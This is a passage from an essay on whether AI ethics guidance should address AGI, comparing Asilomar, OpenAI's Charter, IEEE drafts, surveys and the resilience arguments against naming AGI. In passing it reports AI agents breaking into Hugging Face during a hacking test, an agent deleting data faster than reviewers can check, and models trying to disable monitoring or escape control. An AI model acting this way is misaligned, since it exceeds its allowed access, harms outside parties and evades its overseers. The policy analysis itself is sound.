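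There is little direct evidence on whether a passage about AGI makes readers distrust the rest of a document. Zeng's team and Hagendorff both included drafts of *Ethically Aligned Design* in their comparisons, so its chapter on AGI did not lead them to ignore it, but researchers who collect ethics guidelines are not typical readers. Any distrust probably depends on the wording. Guidance can cover some quite advanced systems without making predictions that could fail publicly, such as "AGI will arrive by 2035 and transform medicine." For example, it could say, "If a supplier gives its software permission to act without approval, tell us before you install it."

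### Whether general principles already cover later systems

The last argument is that a well-written principle applies to new technology without mentioning it. Calo gives the example of the US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers by enforcing a ban on unfair and deceptive practices. The ban has lasted partly because it is largely neutral about technology. By contrast, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 relied on assumptions about how electronic communication would work, and it fits the internet poorly.

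The comparison favours broad wording, but the Commission also has staff who decide what counts as unfair in new cases and can act on their decisions. Calo himself points out that ethics has no hard enforcement mechanism. The ACM can at least take action against its members. Most ethics codes have nobody to decide what an old principle means for a new machine, so readers have to rely more on the wording.

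Principle 2.5 of the ACM code covers advanced AI fairly well without singling it out. If no one can predict a system's risks, the principle requires frequent reassessment and otherwise rules out deployment, so it becomes more demanding as systems become less predictable. However, it does not specify how often to reassess, and withholding deployment does not prevent harm that a model might cause during training or internal tests.

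Human oversight, one of the most common principles in ethics codes, is a harder test. The following version is invented but typical:

*A trained person must review each significant decision before it takes effect, understand the reasons for it, and be able to reverse it or stop the system.*

A bank's loan-scoring tool gives an applicant 540 points, below the cut-off of 600, and lists two missed payments and high debt as the main reasons. A loan officer reads the file, learns that the missed payments happened during a hospital stay, and approves the loan. The officer has done everything the principle requires, and an auditor can confirm this from the file.

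The same bank then uses an AI agent, a system that carries out a task by taking actions on its own. The bank gives the agent access to its computer systems and asks it to cut storage costs over a weekend. The agent takes 4,000 steps, including reading files, running commands, moving data and deleting what looks unused. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each step would need more than 33 hours to check them all.

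| Words in the principle | Loan-scoring tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| "a trained person" | A loan officer who knows the lending rules | Still useful, but the person needs different training, such as how to limit the agent's access |
| "each significant decision" | Approving or refusing one application | Little help, because a step that looks trivial may turn out to matter most |
| "before it takes effect" | Before the bank writes to the applicant | Fails, because each step takes effect at once |
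| "understand the reasons" | The tool lists the main factors | Possible for a few steps, but not for 4,000 |
| "reverse it" | The officer approves the loan anyway | Works only for steps that someone can undo |
| "stop the system" | Staff turn off the tool and assess loans by hand | Still useful, if someone is watching and the control works in the middle of a task |

The principle's aim still applies, since the bank still wants a person in charge. The phrases "a trained person" and "stop the system" are also still usable as instructions. But the wording that made the principle checkable for loans, "each significant decision before it takes effect", no longer works. A bank that took it literally could not use the agent at all. The bank would more likely treat the whole weekend's work as one decision and review it on Monday, after the agent had deleted the data.

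A better version for the agent would tell the bank to list the actions that need approval in advance, such as deleting data or spending money. It would also require a log the agent cannot alter and regular tests of the stop control. None of this mentions AGI, which supports leaving it out. But someone has to write the new version, and a drafter in 2018 could have written most of it by asking how a person would oversee a system that acts faster than anyone can check.

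Even this version assumes that whoever approves a deletion can tell whether the data is still in use. If the agent's work becomes too complex for anyone at the bank to follow, staff will approve requests they cannot assess, and the principle will need rewriting again.

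## The case for naming advanced AI in guidance

If a bank finds that its oversight principle does not fit an AI agent, it can rewrite the principle, though it may lose some files in the meantime. People who want guidance to name advanced AI worry that such systems could cause irreparable harm before anyone rewrites the guidance. Drafters have acted on this worry since 2016, but most of the passages they produced are too vague to follow.

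### Four reasons to start early

The argument for naming advanced AI starts with how severe its harms could be. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) call for planning against AI risks in proportion to their "expected impact", which is usually the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. For example, a hypothetical accident with a 1% chance of killing a million people has an expected toll of 10,000 deaths, the same as an accident that is certain to kill 10,000.

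The case for a clause also depends on how much it would lower the risk. If an accident would kill a million people, a testing rule that cut its probability from 1% to 0.9% would save 1,000 lives on average. A clause that changes nobody's behaviour would save none, however severe the accident. Severity is therefore a reason to write clauses that change behaviour, but it doesn't justify a clause that only mentions superintelligence.

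The arithmetic depends on an assumed probability, and Floridi would reject even 1% because he sees no reason to expect a superintelligence at all. One researcher interviewed by the Future of Life Institute about its principles said the probability was certainly not zero. The researcher thought even a small chance of a very serious outcome deserved attention from part of the research community, though not from everyone. That view is compatible with leaving AGI out of a hospital's ethics code.

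Three Oxford University researchers, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), give the fullest statement of the policy case in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. They assume that superintelligence could arrive this century, without arguing that it is likely, and work out what would follow for policy. This does not answer Floridi's doubt, but it helps drafters who think the chance is worth some preparation decide what to prepare for.

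They also try to avoid taking sides on political values, using what they call a "vector field" approach. They start from the weight that someone gives to a policy goal today and ask how that weight should change in the special circumstances that superintelligence would bring. For example, one minister might rate the prevention of technological accidents at 2 out of 10 and another at 6. If superintelligence would make accidents far more destructive, both have reason to raise their ratings, perhaps to 5 and 9. The ministers still disagree about how much accidents matter, but their ratings have moved in the same direction, like arrows on a wind map that start in different places and all point north.

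The approach works only if *f* is fairly simple. As Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge, *f* would be just a lookup table if superintelligence had a different implication for every ideology. They also rule out shifts that would be bad for everyone if everyone made them. For instance, superintelligence might give two countries more reason to attack each other, but neither would want "attack each other more" as a general policy.

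They sort the aims that survive into four groups: efficiency, allocation, population and process. Efficiency covers whatever protects or enlarges the total benefits available. That includes avoiding destruction by AI, but also getting the benefits soon enough for people alive now to enjoy them. Someone who hopes that superintelligence will cure ageing has a reason to want it quickly. So naming advanced AI in policy does not automatically favour caution, although most documents that name it do so as a warning.

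Safeguards also take years to build. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) describes a common route in which companies try out different practices, the best become accepted, standards bodies adopt them and legislators write them into law. These stages often overlap, but a government that waited for AGI before encouraging the first could still be years from the last. Bostrom and colleagues recommend working on existing problems of global cooperation partly to gain practice.

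Early preparation can also be wrong. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) recalls that OpenAI, the company he runs, was nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, and he calls that worry misplaced. But this mistake was much easier to correct than a mistaken release would have been, because a company can release a model's weights later but cannot recall them once others have copied them.

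The third step in the case for naming advanced AI is that some choices cannot be undone. Bostrom and colleagues give the extreme case of a weapon that a superintelligence helps to discover and that is then cheap for anyone to build. However, some of the remedies they consider would be just as hard to reverse. One is to prefer a path of development that gives a single actor enough power to stabilise the world in an emergency. If that turned out to be the wrong actor, nobody could correct the mistake. Irreversibility is therefore a better reason to keep options open than to adopt any particular plan.

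Finally, a norm is easiest to agree on before developers start racing to be first. Developers in a race may spend less on safety research and refuse to wait for tests. A laboratory also gives up much less by promising to slow down when it has no product than when it has investors and close rivals.

### What the early documents ask for

Four early documents name AGI or superintelligence and say something about what should happen. The table places their provisions on the four-level scale.

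| Document | Provision | Level | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, 19 | Avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI | Aspiration | Whose assumptions, and in which decisions |
| Asilomar, 20 | Plan for advanced AI with care and resources that match its importance | Aspiration | Who plans, and who pays |
| Asilomar, 21 | Plan for and reduce risks in proportion to their expected impact | Aspiration | Who does it, and how they estimate the impact |
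| Asilomar, 22 | Put strict safety and control measures on self-improving or self-replicating AI | Aspiration | Which measures, and who applies them |
| Asilomar, 23 | Develop superintelligence only for widely shared ideals and for all humanity | Aspiration | A way to tell whether a project qualifies |
| OpenAI Charter | Stop competing with a careful project that is close to AGI, and assist it | Operative provision | An outside judge of when the duty applies |
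| Beijing principles | Encourage research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence, and consider long-term strategy | Aspiration | Who encourages it, and with what |
| IEEE drafts | A chapter on the safety of AGI and superintelligence | Draft recommendations only | A place in the 2019 edition |

Most of the table supports the common objection that clauses on advanced AI are mere aspirations. Of the five Asilomar items, Principle 22 comes closest to an exception, because it picks out a type of system and uses the word "must", though it doesn't specify who must act. A drafter could make it specific without knowing anything about superintelligence. An invented version might read, "A developer that uses a model to design or train its successor must tell the national regulator which decisions the model makes, before training starts." The original is vague because its drafters wanted a short statement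 that many people would sign, and about 1,200 AI and robotics researchers signed it.

A 2023 California resolution, reproduced by the legislation-tracking website LegiScan, recites the Asilomar principles in full in a "whereas" clause, the part of a resolution that gives background. A legislature can copy an aspiration as easily as a definition, but copying it creates no new duties.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* in May 2019 with the backing of Tsinghua University, Peking University and several national research institutes. Yi Zeng, the lead drafter, had searched earlier sets of principles for mentions of AGI and superintelligence. The Beijing principles cover both under "Long-term Planning", in two sentences on encouraging research and considering strategy. TechNode's commentary *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) judged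 them more substantive than the OECD's principles, partly because they acknowledged the risks of AGI, but criticized them for lacking concrete steps for implementation.

Both judgements are fair. The clause gives an auditor nothing to check, but it could help a Beijing researcher justify a grant application on AGI risk, which may have some value in a field with few studies.

### The promise to step aside

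The exception in the table is OpenAI's 2018 Charter. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start assisting it. The Charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

This provision of OpenAI's Charter is operative because it names a party and an act that outsiders could observe. Outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether the duty had come into force. Suppose a rival announced that it had a 60% chance of building AGI by 2028. OpenAI could dispute the estimate or the rival's values, or fail to agree on the specifics, which the Charter leaves to case-by-case agreements. Nobody outside the company has any role in deciding whether the duty applies.

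Most of the Charter's other commitments are aspirations, such as doing the research needed to make AGI safe. In a more self-serving passage, OpenAI says it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

A company attracts investors and staff when people believe that its products lead to AGI, and the passage on leadership presents OpenAI's commercial ambition as a duty to humanity. The Decoder makes much the same complaint about OpenAI's newer principles in its headline, *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business*. In those principles, Altman says OpenAI buys huge amounts of computing power, despite its relatively small revenue, because it believes in universal prosperity.

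This is a good reason to be suspicious of developers' clauses, but it does not defeat the case for naming advanced AI, which others have also made. The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit, and Bostrom and colleagues were academics, though the two are not independent because the Institute helped fund their paper. A more useful test of a clause is how much its author would have to give up to keep it. OpenAI would want to stay at the cutting edge anyway, but it could lose most of its business by stepping aside for a competitor, so its promise to do so was worth more than the rest of the Charter.

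OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the promise to step aside as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. The principles Altman published in April 2026 do not contain it. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". He specifies no trigger or action, so this is an aspiration on the four-level scale. He also commits to being transparent about when, how and why the company's operating principles change, but does not mention that the promise is missing.

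Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concludes that the company will no longer step aside. This goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the new principles do not withdraw the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026. But in a June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) names the five new principles as the ones that guide its work. A competitor that asked for help under the Charter's old clause could not be sure that OpenAI still considered itself bound by it.

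The episode supports the claim that norms are easier to agree on early. Desmarais describes the OpenAI of 2018 as a young non-profit research organisation, and reports that by April 2026 its rival Anthropic was valued at $800 billion, on a par with OpenAI. Few boards would now sign away that much value. But a norm agreed early may not last until it is needed if it depends on the goodwill of the party it restrains. OpenAI made its promise when it had little to lose, and could leave it out of its next statement of principles when it had much more to lose.

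### The chapter that IEEE left out

IEEE's 2016 and 2017 drafts of *Ethically Aligned Design* both had a chapter on AGI and superintelligence. Explore AI Ethics (2017) outlines the second draft, where the chapter's first technical issue concerned systems that act with more autonomy across a wider range of domains. This describes today's AI agents quite well.

The first full edition came out in 2019 without the chapter. In the acknowledgements, IEEE explains that it could not include three committees' chapters "for timing reasons", and that they might appear later, in the same work or elsewhere, once they passed review. The other two chapters covered autonomous weapons and extended reality, which includes virtual reality headsets.

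There is little reason to doubt this explanation. IEEE also cut the material on headsets, which an editor trying to remove speculation would probably have kept, and it thanked the AGI committee's leaders by name. Still, an engineer who reads the 2019 edition will find no chapter on AGI among its eleven. The delay also slightly supports the claim about lead times, because volunteers had a draft in 2016 and three years were not enough to get it through review, even though it placed no duty on anyone.

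### Fifty practices for companies that want to build AGI

In spring 2023, Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI tested whether experts could agree on something more concrete. They invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. The term covered companies that said they aimed to build AGI, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Microsoft and Meta because they did similar research. Fifty-one people replied, rating the statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

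Agreement was very high. For the average practice, 85.2% of respondents agreed and 4.6% disagreed. Seven practices had the support of 98%, including these five, which also had the highest average scores:

- assessing risks before releasing a model
- testing models for dangerous capabilities
- having third parties audit models
- restricting unsafe uses
- red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses

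Each of these names a party and an action, and others can see whether the party has taken it. A standard would have to specify more, such as who counts as a third party, but these are already much more specific than "superintelligence should benefit all humanity". The survey is good evidence that people could write concrete duties for AGI developers in 2023.

The survey is weaker evidence that the fifty practices were the right ones. The organisers chose people for their expertise in AGI safety and governance, so most probably already accepted that the subject mattered. The median respondent took 11 minutes and the average respondent rated about 45 statements, which allows roughly 15 seconds for each. In that time, a respondent could approve of an audit in principle but not consider what it would cost.

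Respondents gave the lowest average score, 0.4, to notifying other labs. This must also be the one practice that fell short of majority support, since the published figures for disagreement, neutrality and "I don't know" leave only about 42% in favour. Avoiding sudden jumps in capability scored second-lowest, and scrutiny of one lab by another third-lowest. Bostrom and colleagues treat races and failed coordination as central dangers of the transition to superintelligence, yet the specialists in this survey were least sure about the measures that require rivals to cooperate.

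Respondents from AI companies were more favourable (an average of 1.54) than those from civil society (1.36) or universities (1.16). Self-interest could explain the gap, because the list drew partly on what individual companies were already doing or planning, so their staff were to some extent endorsing their own practices. Company staff may also have wanted more safeguards because they saw the risks at close hand. The survey data do not show which explanation is right, and there was no significant difference between the groups on any single practice.

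Counting how many of the fifty practices are now in use would require checking each one at each company, but a few changes are clear. Some companies were already assessing risks before release and testing for dangerous capabilities in 2023, and written plans for managing such risks have since become more common. OpenAI has narrowed its testing in at least one area. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the company stopped one kind of assessment before release and no longer regards mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI still assesses other risks before release, so an auditor who asked only whether it does such assessments would have recorded no change.

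Schuett and colleagues also note that most of the practices are not specific to AGI labs and might suit other developers of general-purpose systems. The list gives duties to companies that hope to build AGI, but they carry out those duties on their current models, and the list contains much less guidance on what a company should do once it has built AGI.

### A ban, an accord and a checklist

Three more recent texts focus on superintelligence or AGI. The first is the Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which has more than 100,000 signatures. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can do so safely and controllably, and strong public support. In 2017 the same institute had asked only that superintelligence serve everyone.

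The statement is not binding. Its signatories presumably want governments to impose the ban, but it does not name governments or explain how an inspector would recognise a project to develop superintelligence before the project succeeded. On the four-level scale it is an aspiration, though a far more demanding one than Asilomar's. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 was also only a request, but it was more precise. It called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Although that threshold was rough, anyone could tell whether a lab had complied.

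President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The voluntary accord covers internal controls and an outside auditor. The promise of an auditor is close to an operative provision, because each company either appoints one or does not. The value of the audit will depend on what the auditor may see and who reads the findings. An auditor of a company's controls need not examine its models, so keeping the promise would not necessarily deliver the model audits that almost everyone in the 2023 survey wanted. Although the accord's title refers to superintelligence, auditors can inspect only the systems and procedures that a company already has.

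The third text, *From Trustworthy AI to Superintelligence Governance* (2026), is a research proposal in the form of a preprint without peer review. It examines whether Europe's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, a voluntary questionnaire the HLEG released in 2020 for organisations to assess their own systems, could be extended to AGI. The preprint draws on pilots in which teams used the list on technology for healthcare and ageing. Results were best on transparency and worst on technical robustness and safety. A questionnaire can record who is responsible for a system, but it cannot produce the engineering tests that show whether the system is safe. The systems also kept changing after the teams had filled in their answers.

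The proposed remedy, "ALTAI+", keeps the questionnaire as a first layer and adds continuous monitoring, independent audits and coordination between organisations. For the riskiest requirements, an organisation would have to supply evidence such as test results and incident logs. ALTAI+ is not binding, because it is a proposal to extend a voluntary tool, but a regulator could easily turn the demand for evidence into a legal requirement.

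The evidence behind it is limited, because the pilots involved software for particular healthcare uses and applying their results to superintelligence is an extrapolation. The text also seems only lightly edited. It credits an AI assistant with help on structure and language, and phrases that the assistant apparently addressed to the people it was helping, such as "Your internal material notes", remain in the argument. The findings about self-assessment are still plausible, since they concern problems the teams had with ordinary software, and the additions that follow from them would be useful for a hospital's current systems whether or not AGI arrives.

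## The case for guidance that does not depend on when AGI arrives

Several writers want guidance to consist mostly of measures that would help even if nobody ever built AGI, so that drafters need not decide whether or when it is coming. A hospital, for example, would benefit from keeping incident logs and monitoring its software continuously, as ALTAI+ proposes. AlgorithmWatch and the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, base their case on the harm that powerful systems already do, and ask who is responsible for it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base theirs on the history of earlier technologies. Other academics, several of them at Cambridge and Oxford, think it was a mistake to sort the problems into near-term and long-term.

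### What AlgorithmWatch accepts and rejects

AlgorithmWatch is the non-profit organisation whose inventory of guidelines Corrêa's team used. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that future people matter and that increasingly powerful models bring long-term dangers. They want guardrails for an uncertain future and are willing to borrow forecasting methods from other fields.

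They object to making AGI the main subject of the debate, and to the reasoning of two movements that often do so, longtermism and effective altruism. They define longtermism as the view that the far-future effects of our actions should dominate decisions. Effective altruists try to do good based on evidence, usually by impartial calculation.

Loi and colleagues object, among other things, to technological determinism. If a government takes superintelligence as given, the remaining question is how to make it pursue human goals, and citizens never get to choose what kinds of AI they want or who should build them. Loi and colleagues quote Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. Their objection applies well to Altman, but not to everyone who writes about superintelligence. The people who signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence asked for a ban, which would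 be pointless if they thought the technology was inevitable.

Loi and colleagues also object to false precision. A longtermist can multiply a 1% chance of extinction by a practically infinite number of future people and get a result that outweighs any present concern. But the 1% usually comes from asking experts for their personal judgement about something unprecedented, so it is not a known probability like the odds of a coin flip.

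The first half of this objection is much weaker than the second, because the case for preparing does not depend on future generations. If we count only the eight billion people alive now, a 1% chance of killing everyone means 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance means 800,000. Both tolls are serious, but nobody has a reliable way to choose between the two probabilities.

Their last philosophical objection is that the calculations only look neutral. Almost everyone agrees that extinction is bad, and lives are easy to count, but dignity and justice are harder to quantify, so the calculations tend to leave them out. Under a rights-based ethics, a benefit to one person cannot simply outweigh a violation of another person's basic rights. Choosing a framework that adds up expected benefits means rejecting that view before debating any policy.

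Loi and colleagues suspect that longtermists also overlook dangers with complicated causes, though they acknowledge that it would take empirical research to show how common this bias is. For example, violations of human rights could erode democracy, and weakened democracies could fail to cooperate against an existential threat. They consider this about as plausible a route to the collapse of civilisation as misaligned AI. If they are right about this route, a longtermist has reason to care about human rights today.

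In their position paper, Loi and colleagues also report that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, directed $336 million to AI safety research. They argue that distant risks suit AI companies, because a controllable superintelligence would not hurt profits and an uncontrollable one would make profits irrelevant. This argument leaves out the remedies that some people worried about superintelligence propose. The six-month pause in training that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023 would have been expensive for the companies. Researchers have run experiments on the separate question of whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms.

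AlgorithmWatch's alternative is "rights-first, participatory, and evidence-led". It includes tools for fundamental rights impact assessments, in which an organisation works out how a system could affect people's rights and asks a range of people for their views. AlgorithmWatch has studied election misinformation from language models in Germany and Switzerland, and found that safeguards did not effectively protect regional candidates. It has also investigated data centres, discrimination and the working conditions of people who train AI.

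Most of this describes AlgorithmWatch's own work, so a ministry could copy little beyond the impact assessments. The guardrails for an uncertain future count as an aspiration on the four-level scale because the paper does not specify what they should do or who should install them.

### Who answers for a model with no fixed use

AlgorithmWatch had already backed more specific demands in April 2023, when it joined a policy brief on the draft EU AI Act, *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (2023). Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute led the work with researchers from several other organisations, including Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *AI Experts Say GPAI Poses Serious Risk* (2023), 57 institutions and individuals signed the brief.

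The European Commission's original draft of the Act effectively exempted developers from several requirements if they designed a system without a specific use in mind. The brief opposed any such exemption, and the final Act covers general-purpose models.

Suppose a recruiter pastes forty CVs into a chatbot that favours men because of the text it learned from. The recruiter cannot inspect that text or retrain the model. The developer can do both, but might point to a line in its terms of service that forbids use in hiring. As the AI Now Institute summarises the brief, developers should not be able to escape responsibility with a standard disclaimer, because responsibility would then fall on customers who lack the access and resources to deal with every risk. The brief would also make developers accountable for their data and design choices from the start, and would not limit the rules to chatbots.

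Kak, West and their co-authors argued for model-based guidance without mentioning AGI. They derived duties on models from harm that models had already caused, although people often associate such duties with worries about future catastrophe.

The brief is less helpful on what a developer should have to prove. It warns against endorsing narrow evaluation methods, which could become a box-ticking exercise while researchers still disagree about how to test these models. That worry was reasonable in 2023, but the warning gives drafters of operative provisions little to write down. They could start with standard documentation of training data, since an auditor can at least check whether it exists.

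### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, also emphasise today's institutions. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which had enormous effects but spread over decades and stayed under human control. They expect the same of AI because organisations have to turn a new method into products and then change how people work.

Medicine illustrates the delay. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Failures like this make hospitals cautious. Use outside medicine was also lighter than headlines suggested. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

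Narayanan and Kapoor try to give policy advice that doesn't require policymakers to accept this forecast, because otherwise it would depend on timelines as much as anyone else's. They doubt that evidence will settle the dispute between people who expect superintelligence and people who don't, and they reject cost-benefit analysis as a way around that dispute. Insurers can price the risk of car accidents because they have records of many similar ones, but nobody has such records for AI catastrophes.

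Instead they propose two tests for a policy. It should be acceptable to people with a wide range of values, which counts against restrictions on freedom that people could reasonably reject. It should also be robust, meaning it still helps, or at least does no harm, if its assumptions turn out to be wrong.

The measures they favour aim at resilience, the capacity to limit damage when something goes wrong. They sort them into four groups.

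| Group | Examples | Useful whatever AI becomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting society in general | A free press, fair labour markets | Yes |
| Building the capacity to respond | Research on risks, technical expertise in government, transparency from developers | Yes |
| Direct defences | Early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers | Yes |
| Spreading AI and its oversight widely | Open models, competition, several regulators | No, because these could make a superintelligence harder to control |

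Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing the measures in the last row cautiously for now, while preparing to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. This is an important concession, because it means that about a quarter of their scheme relies on their own forecast, although the rest does not need one.

They also want governments to reject nonproliferation, their term for limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences to build it or bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download. They think such limits would be very hard to enforce, because the knowledge is already widespread, and would leave society dependent on a few companies. A review in Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, points out that this argument does not extend to laws on harms that generative AI already causes, such as deepfakes and job losses.

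A later incident fits poorly with the essay's account of AI risk. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to an August investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that AI's risks arise mainly in deployment, and they expected a badly behaved system to fail tests in less critical settings before anyone trusted it with important decisions. In this case, the test itself harmed an outside company. The incident still supports the monitoring they recommend.

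By then, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) had refined their position in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which separates two claims that readers had treated as one. They expect gradual effects on jobs because adoption is slow. Slow adoption offers little protection against misuse, because an attacker need not wait for an organisation to reorganise. They instead base their case for resilience against misuse on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

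They also say a government intervention can be "extraordinary" because it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. By this standard they treat export controls on chips as modest, and they think testing models before release could give defenders useful time.

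Kapoor and Narayanan are less confident in this essay than in its predecessor that institutions will cope. They expect a rough transition for poorly defended services such as schools, hospitals and power grids. They also admit that the United States government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience needs. Even transparency and auditing, which both sides of the argument support, had not led to concrete federal action. This seriously weakens the case for relying on resilience, because even measures that suit every future must be carried out to be useful.

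### What "near" and "long" leave out

AlgorithmWatch attacks longtermism, but other writers have tried to stop the two sides from treating each other as rivals. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) describes a split between "presentists", who want attention on existing AI, and "futurists", who want it on what AI may become.

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued that it was a mistake to see immediate challenges, such as privacy and algorithmic bias, as disconnected from less certain ones, such as AI with broad superhuman capabilities. Separate communities studied the two sets of issues, but Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that the issues have many connections, which deserve more attention.

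Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went further and took the labels apart. They found that people use "near" and "long" for four different things:

- **Capabilities:** whether the problem comes from current AI or from much more advanced systems.
- **Impacts:** whether the effects on society are immediate or lie far in the future.
- **Certainty:** how well people understand the problem.
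- **Extremity:** how large the harm could be.

Each of these is a matter of degree. The table applies them to four concerns, with rough ratings for illustration.

| Concern | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A CV tool rejects qualified women | Current | Immediate | High | Moderate |
| AI products that need personal data change what people expect of privacy | Current | Over decades | Low | Large |
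| Agents break into other companies' systems | Current | Immediate | Medium | Possibly very large |
| A superintelligence escapes human control | Far more advanced | Permanent | Low | Extreme |

In every column, the CV tool is "near-term" and the superintelligence is "long-term". The two concerns in between fit neither label. A code with one chapter on near-term risks and another on long-term risks could easily leave out the gradual change in privacy, which Prunkl and Whittlestone use as an example of a neglected question. Corrêa's team later combined several of these dimensions in its definition of long-term problems.

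The labels also hide what people disagree about. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real dispute was over whether work on the risk today is important and likely to achieve anything. Andrew Ng, another computer scientist, made the sceptical case by comparing worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars.

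A better forecast would not settle every argument about guidance on advanced AI. Two officials could both expect AGI in 2045 and still disagree about whether to include a clause on it, because one thinks early rules would help and the other thinks they would be obsolete by then. Forecasts still matter to many people, as Prunkl and Whittlestone acknowledge, because preparation looks much more urgent to someone who expects rapid progress.

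### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) accept the disagreement and look for a way to work around it. Stix was coordinating the HLEG at the time. They propose an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law for an agreement in which people adopt a rule or policy together without settling why it is right. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is one of their examples.

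They recommend such an agreement only where the underlying dispute looks hard to resolve and a practical problem is urgent. They suggest it might work in areas including the military use of AI, disinformation, and norms for publishing research that others could misuse. In the case of publication norms, one researcher might worry about criminals and another about the open development of advanced AI, but both could support a review before publication.

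Stix and Maas also argue that divided experts lose influence over policy. They contrast a damaging public quarrel among nanotechnology experts in 2003 with the campaign against anti-ballistic missile systems, in which scientists agreed on concrete goals and contributed to a 1972 arms control treaty. The contrast gives their argument some support, but a few selected cases cannot show that unity caused the different outcomes, and the United States and the Soviet Union had their own reasons to sign the treaty.

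They acknowledge that the agreement may break down when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out how far it extends. It may also cut short a conversation that would have led to a better policy. Worst of all, people may agree only on something vague, such as that developers should be responsible, which would hide the dispute without changing anyone's behaviour. The approach therefore needs operative provisions to be worth using.

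### Incident reporting as an example

Mandatory incident reporting is a good candidate, and Narayanan and Kapoor list a version of it among the measures that would help "regardless of the future of AI". An invented rule might read:

*A developer of a general-purpose model must tell the national regulator, within 15 days of learning of it, about any event in which the model contributed to serious harm or acted outside the limits its operator had set.*

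The rule meets both of Stix and Maas's conditions, because the dispute about AGI shows no sign of ending and incidents are already happening. People could support it for quite different reasons. A civil-society group might want evidence for people a model has harmed, and a way to hold its developer responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor want better information about real failures, because the existing AI Incident Database depends on what journalists happen to report. Someone who fears a loss of control would want early signs that models are exceeding their limits.

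None of them has to accept the others' reasons to vote for the rule. They would probably start to disagree over its details:

- **Near misses.** Someone worried about loss of control would want a report when a model tries to disable its monitoring in a laboratory, even if it fails. A group that helps victims of discrimination may see this as a distraction.
- **Small harms.** That group would want to know about thousands of slightly unfair decisions, none of which counts as "serious harm" by itself.
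- **Publication.** Campaigners would want the reports made public. A security specialist might want some of them kept secret until developers have fixed the weakness.

A drafter can meet some of these demands together, for example by requiring immediate reports of serious events and yearly totals for minor ones. The demands about publication are harder to reconcile because each side's reasons lead to a different rule.

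The agreement could also fail later. After five years without incidents, a sceptic might conclude that the rule was unnecessary, but someone who expects much more capable systems would want to keep it because the incidents that worry them most would still be to come.

The EU AI Act already includes a reporting duty. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* describes important limits to that duty and warns that events like the attack on Hugging Face could go unreported unless regulators interpret the Act in light of its purpose.

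The dates of that attack also reveal a problem with the invented rule. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), the attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July. A duty on developers alone would have produced no report until at least 20 July, because OpenAI had not made that finding before then. The rule should therefore let victims report too, which all three kinds of supporter could accept.

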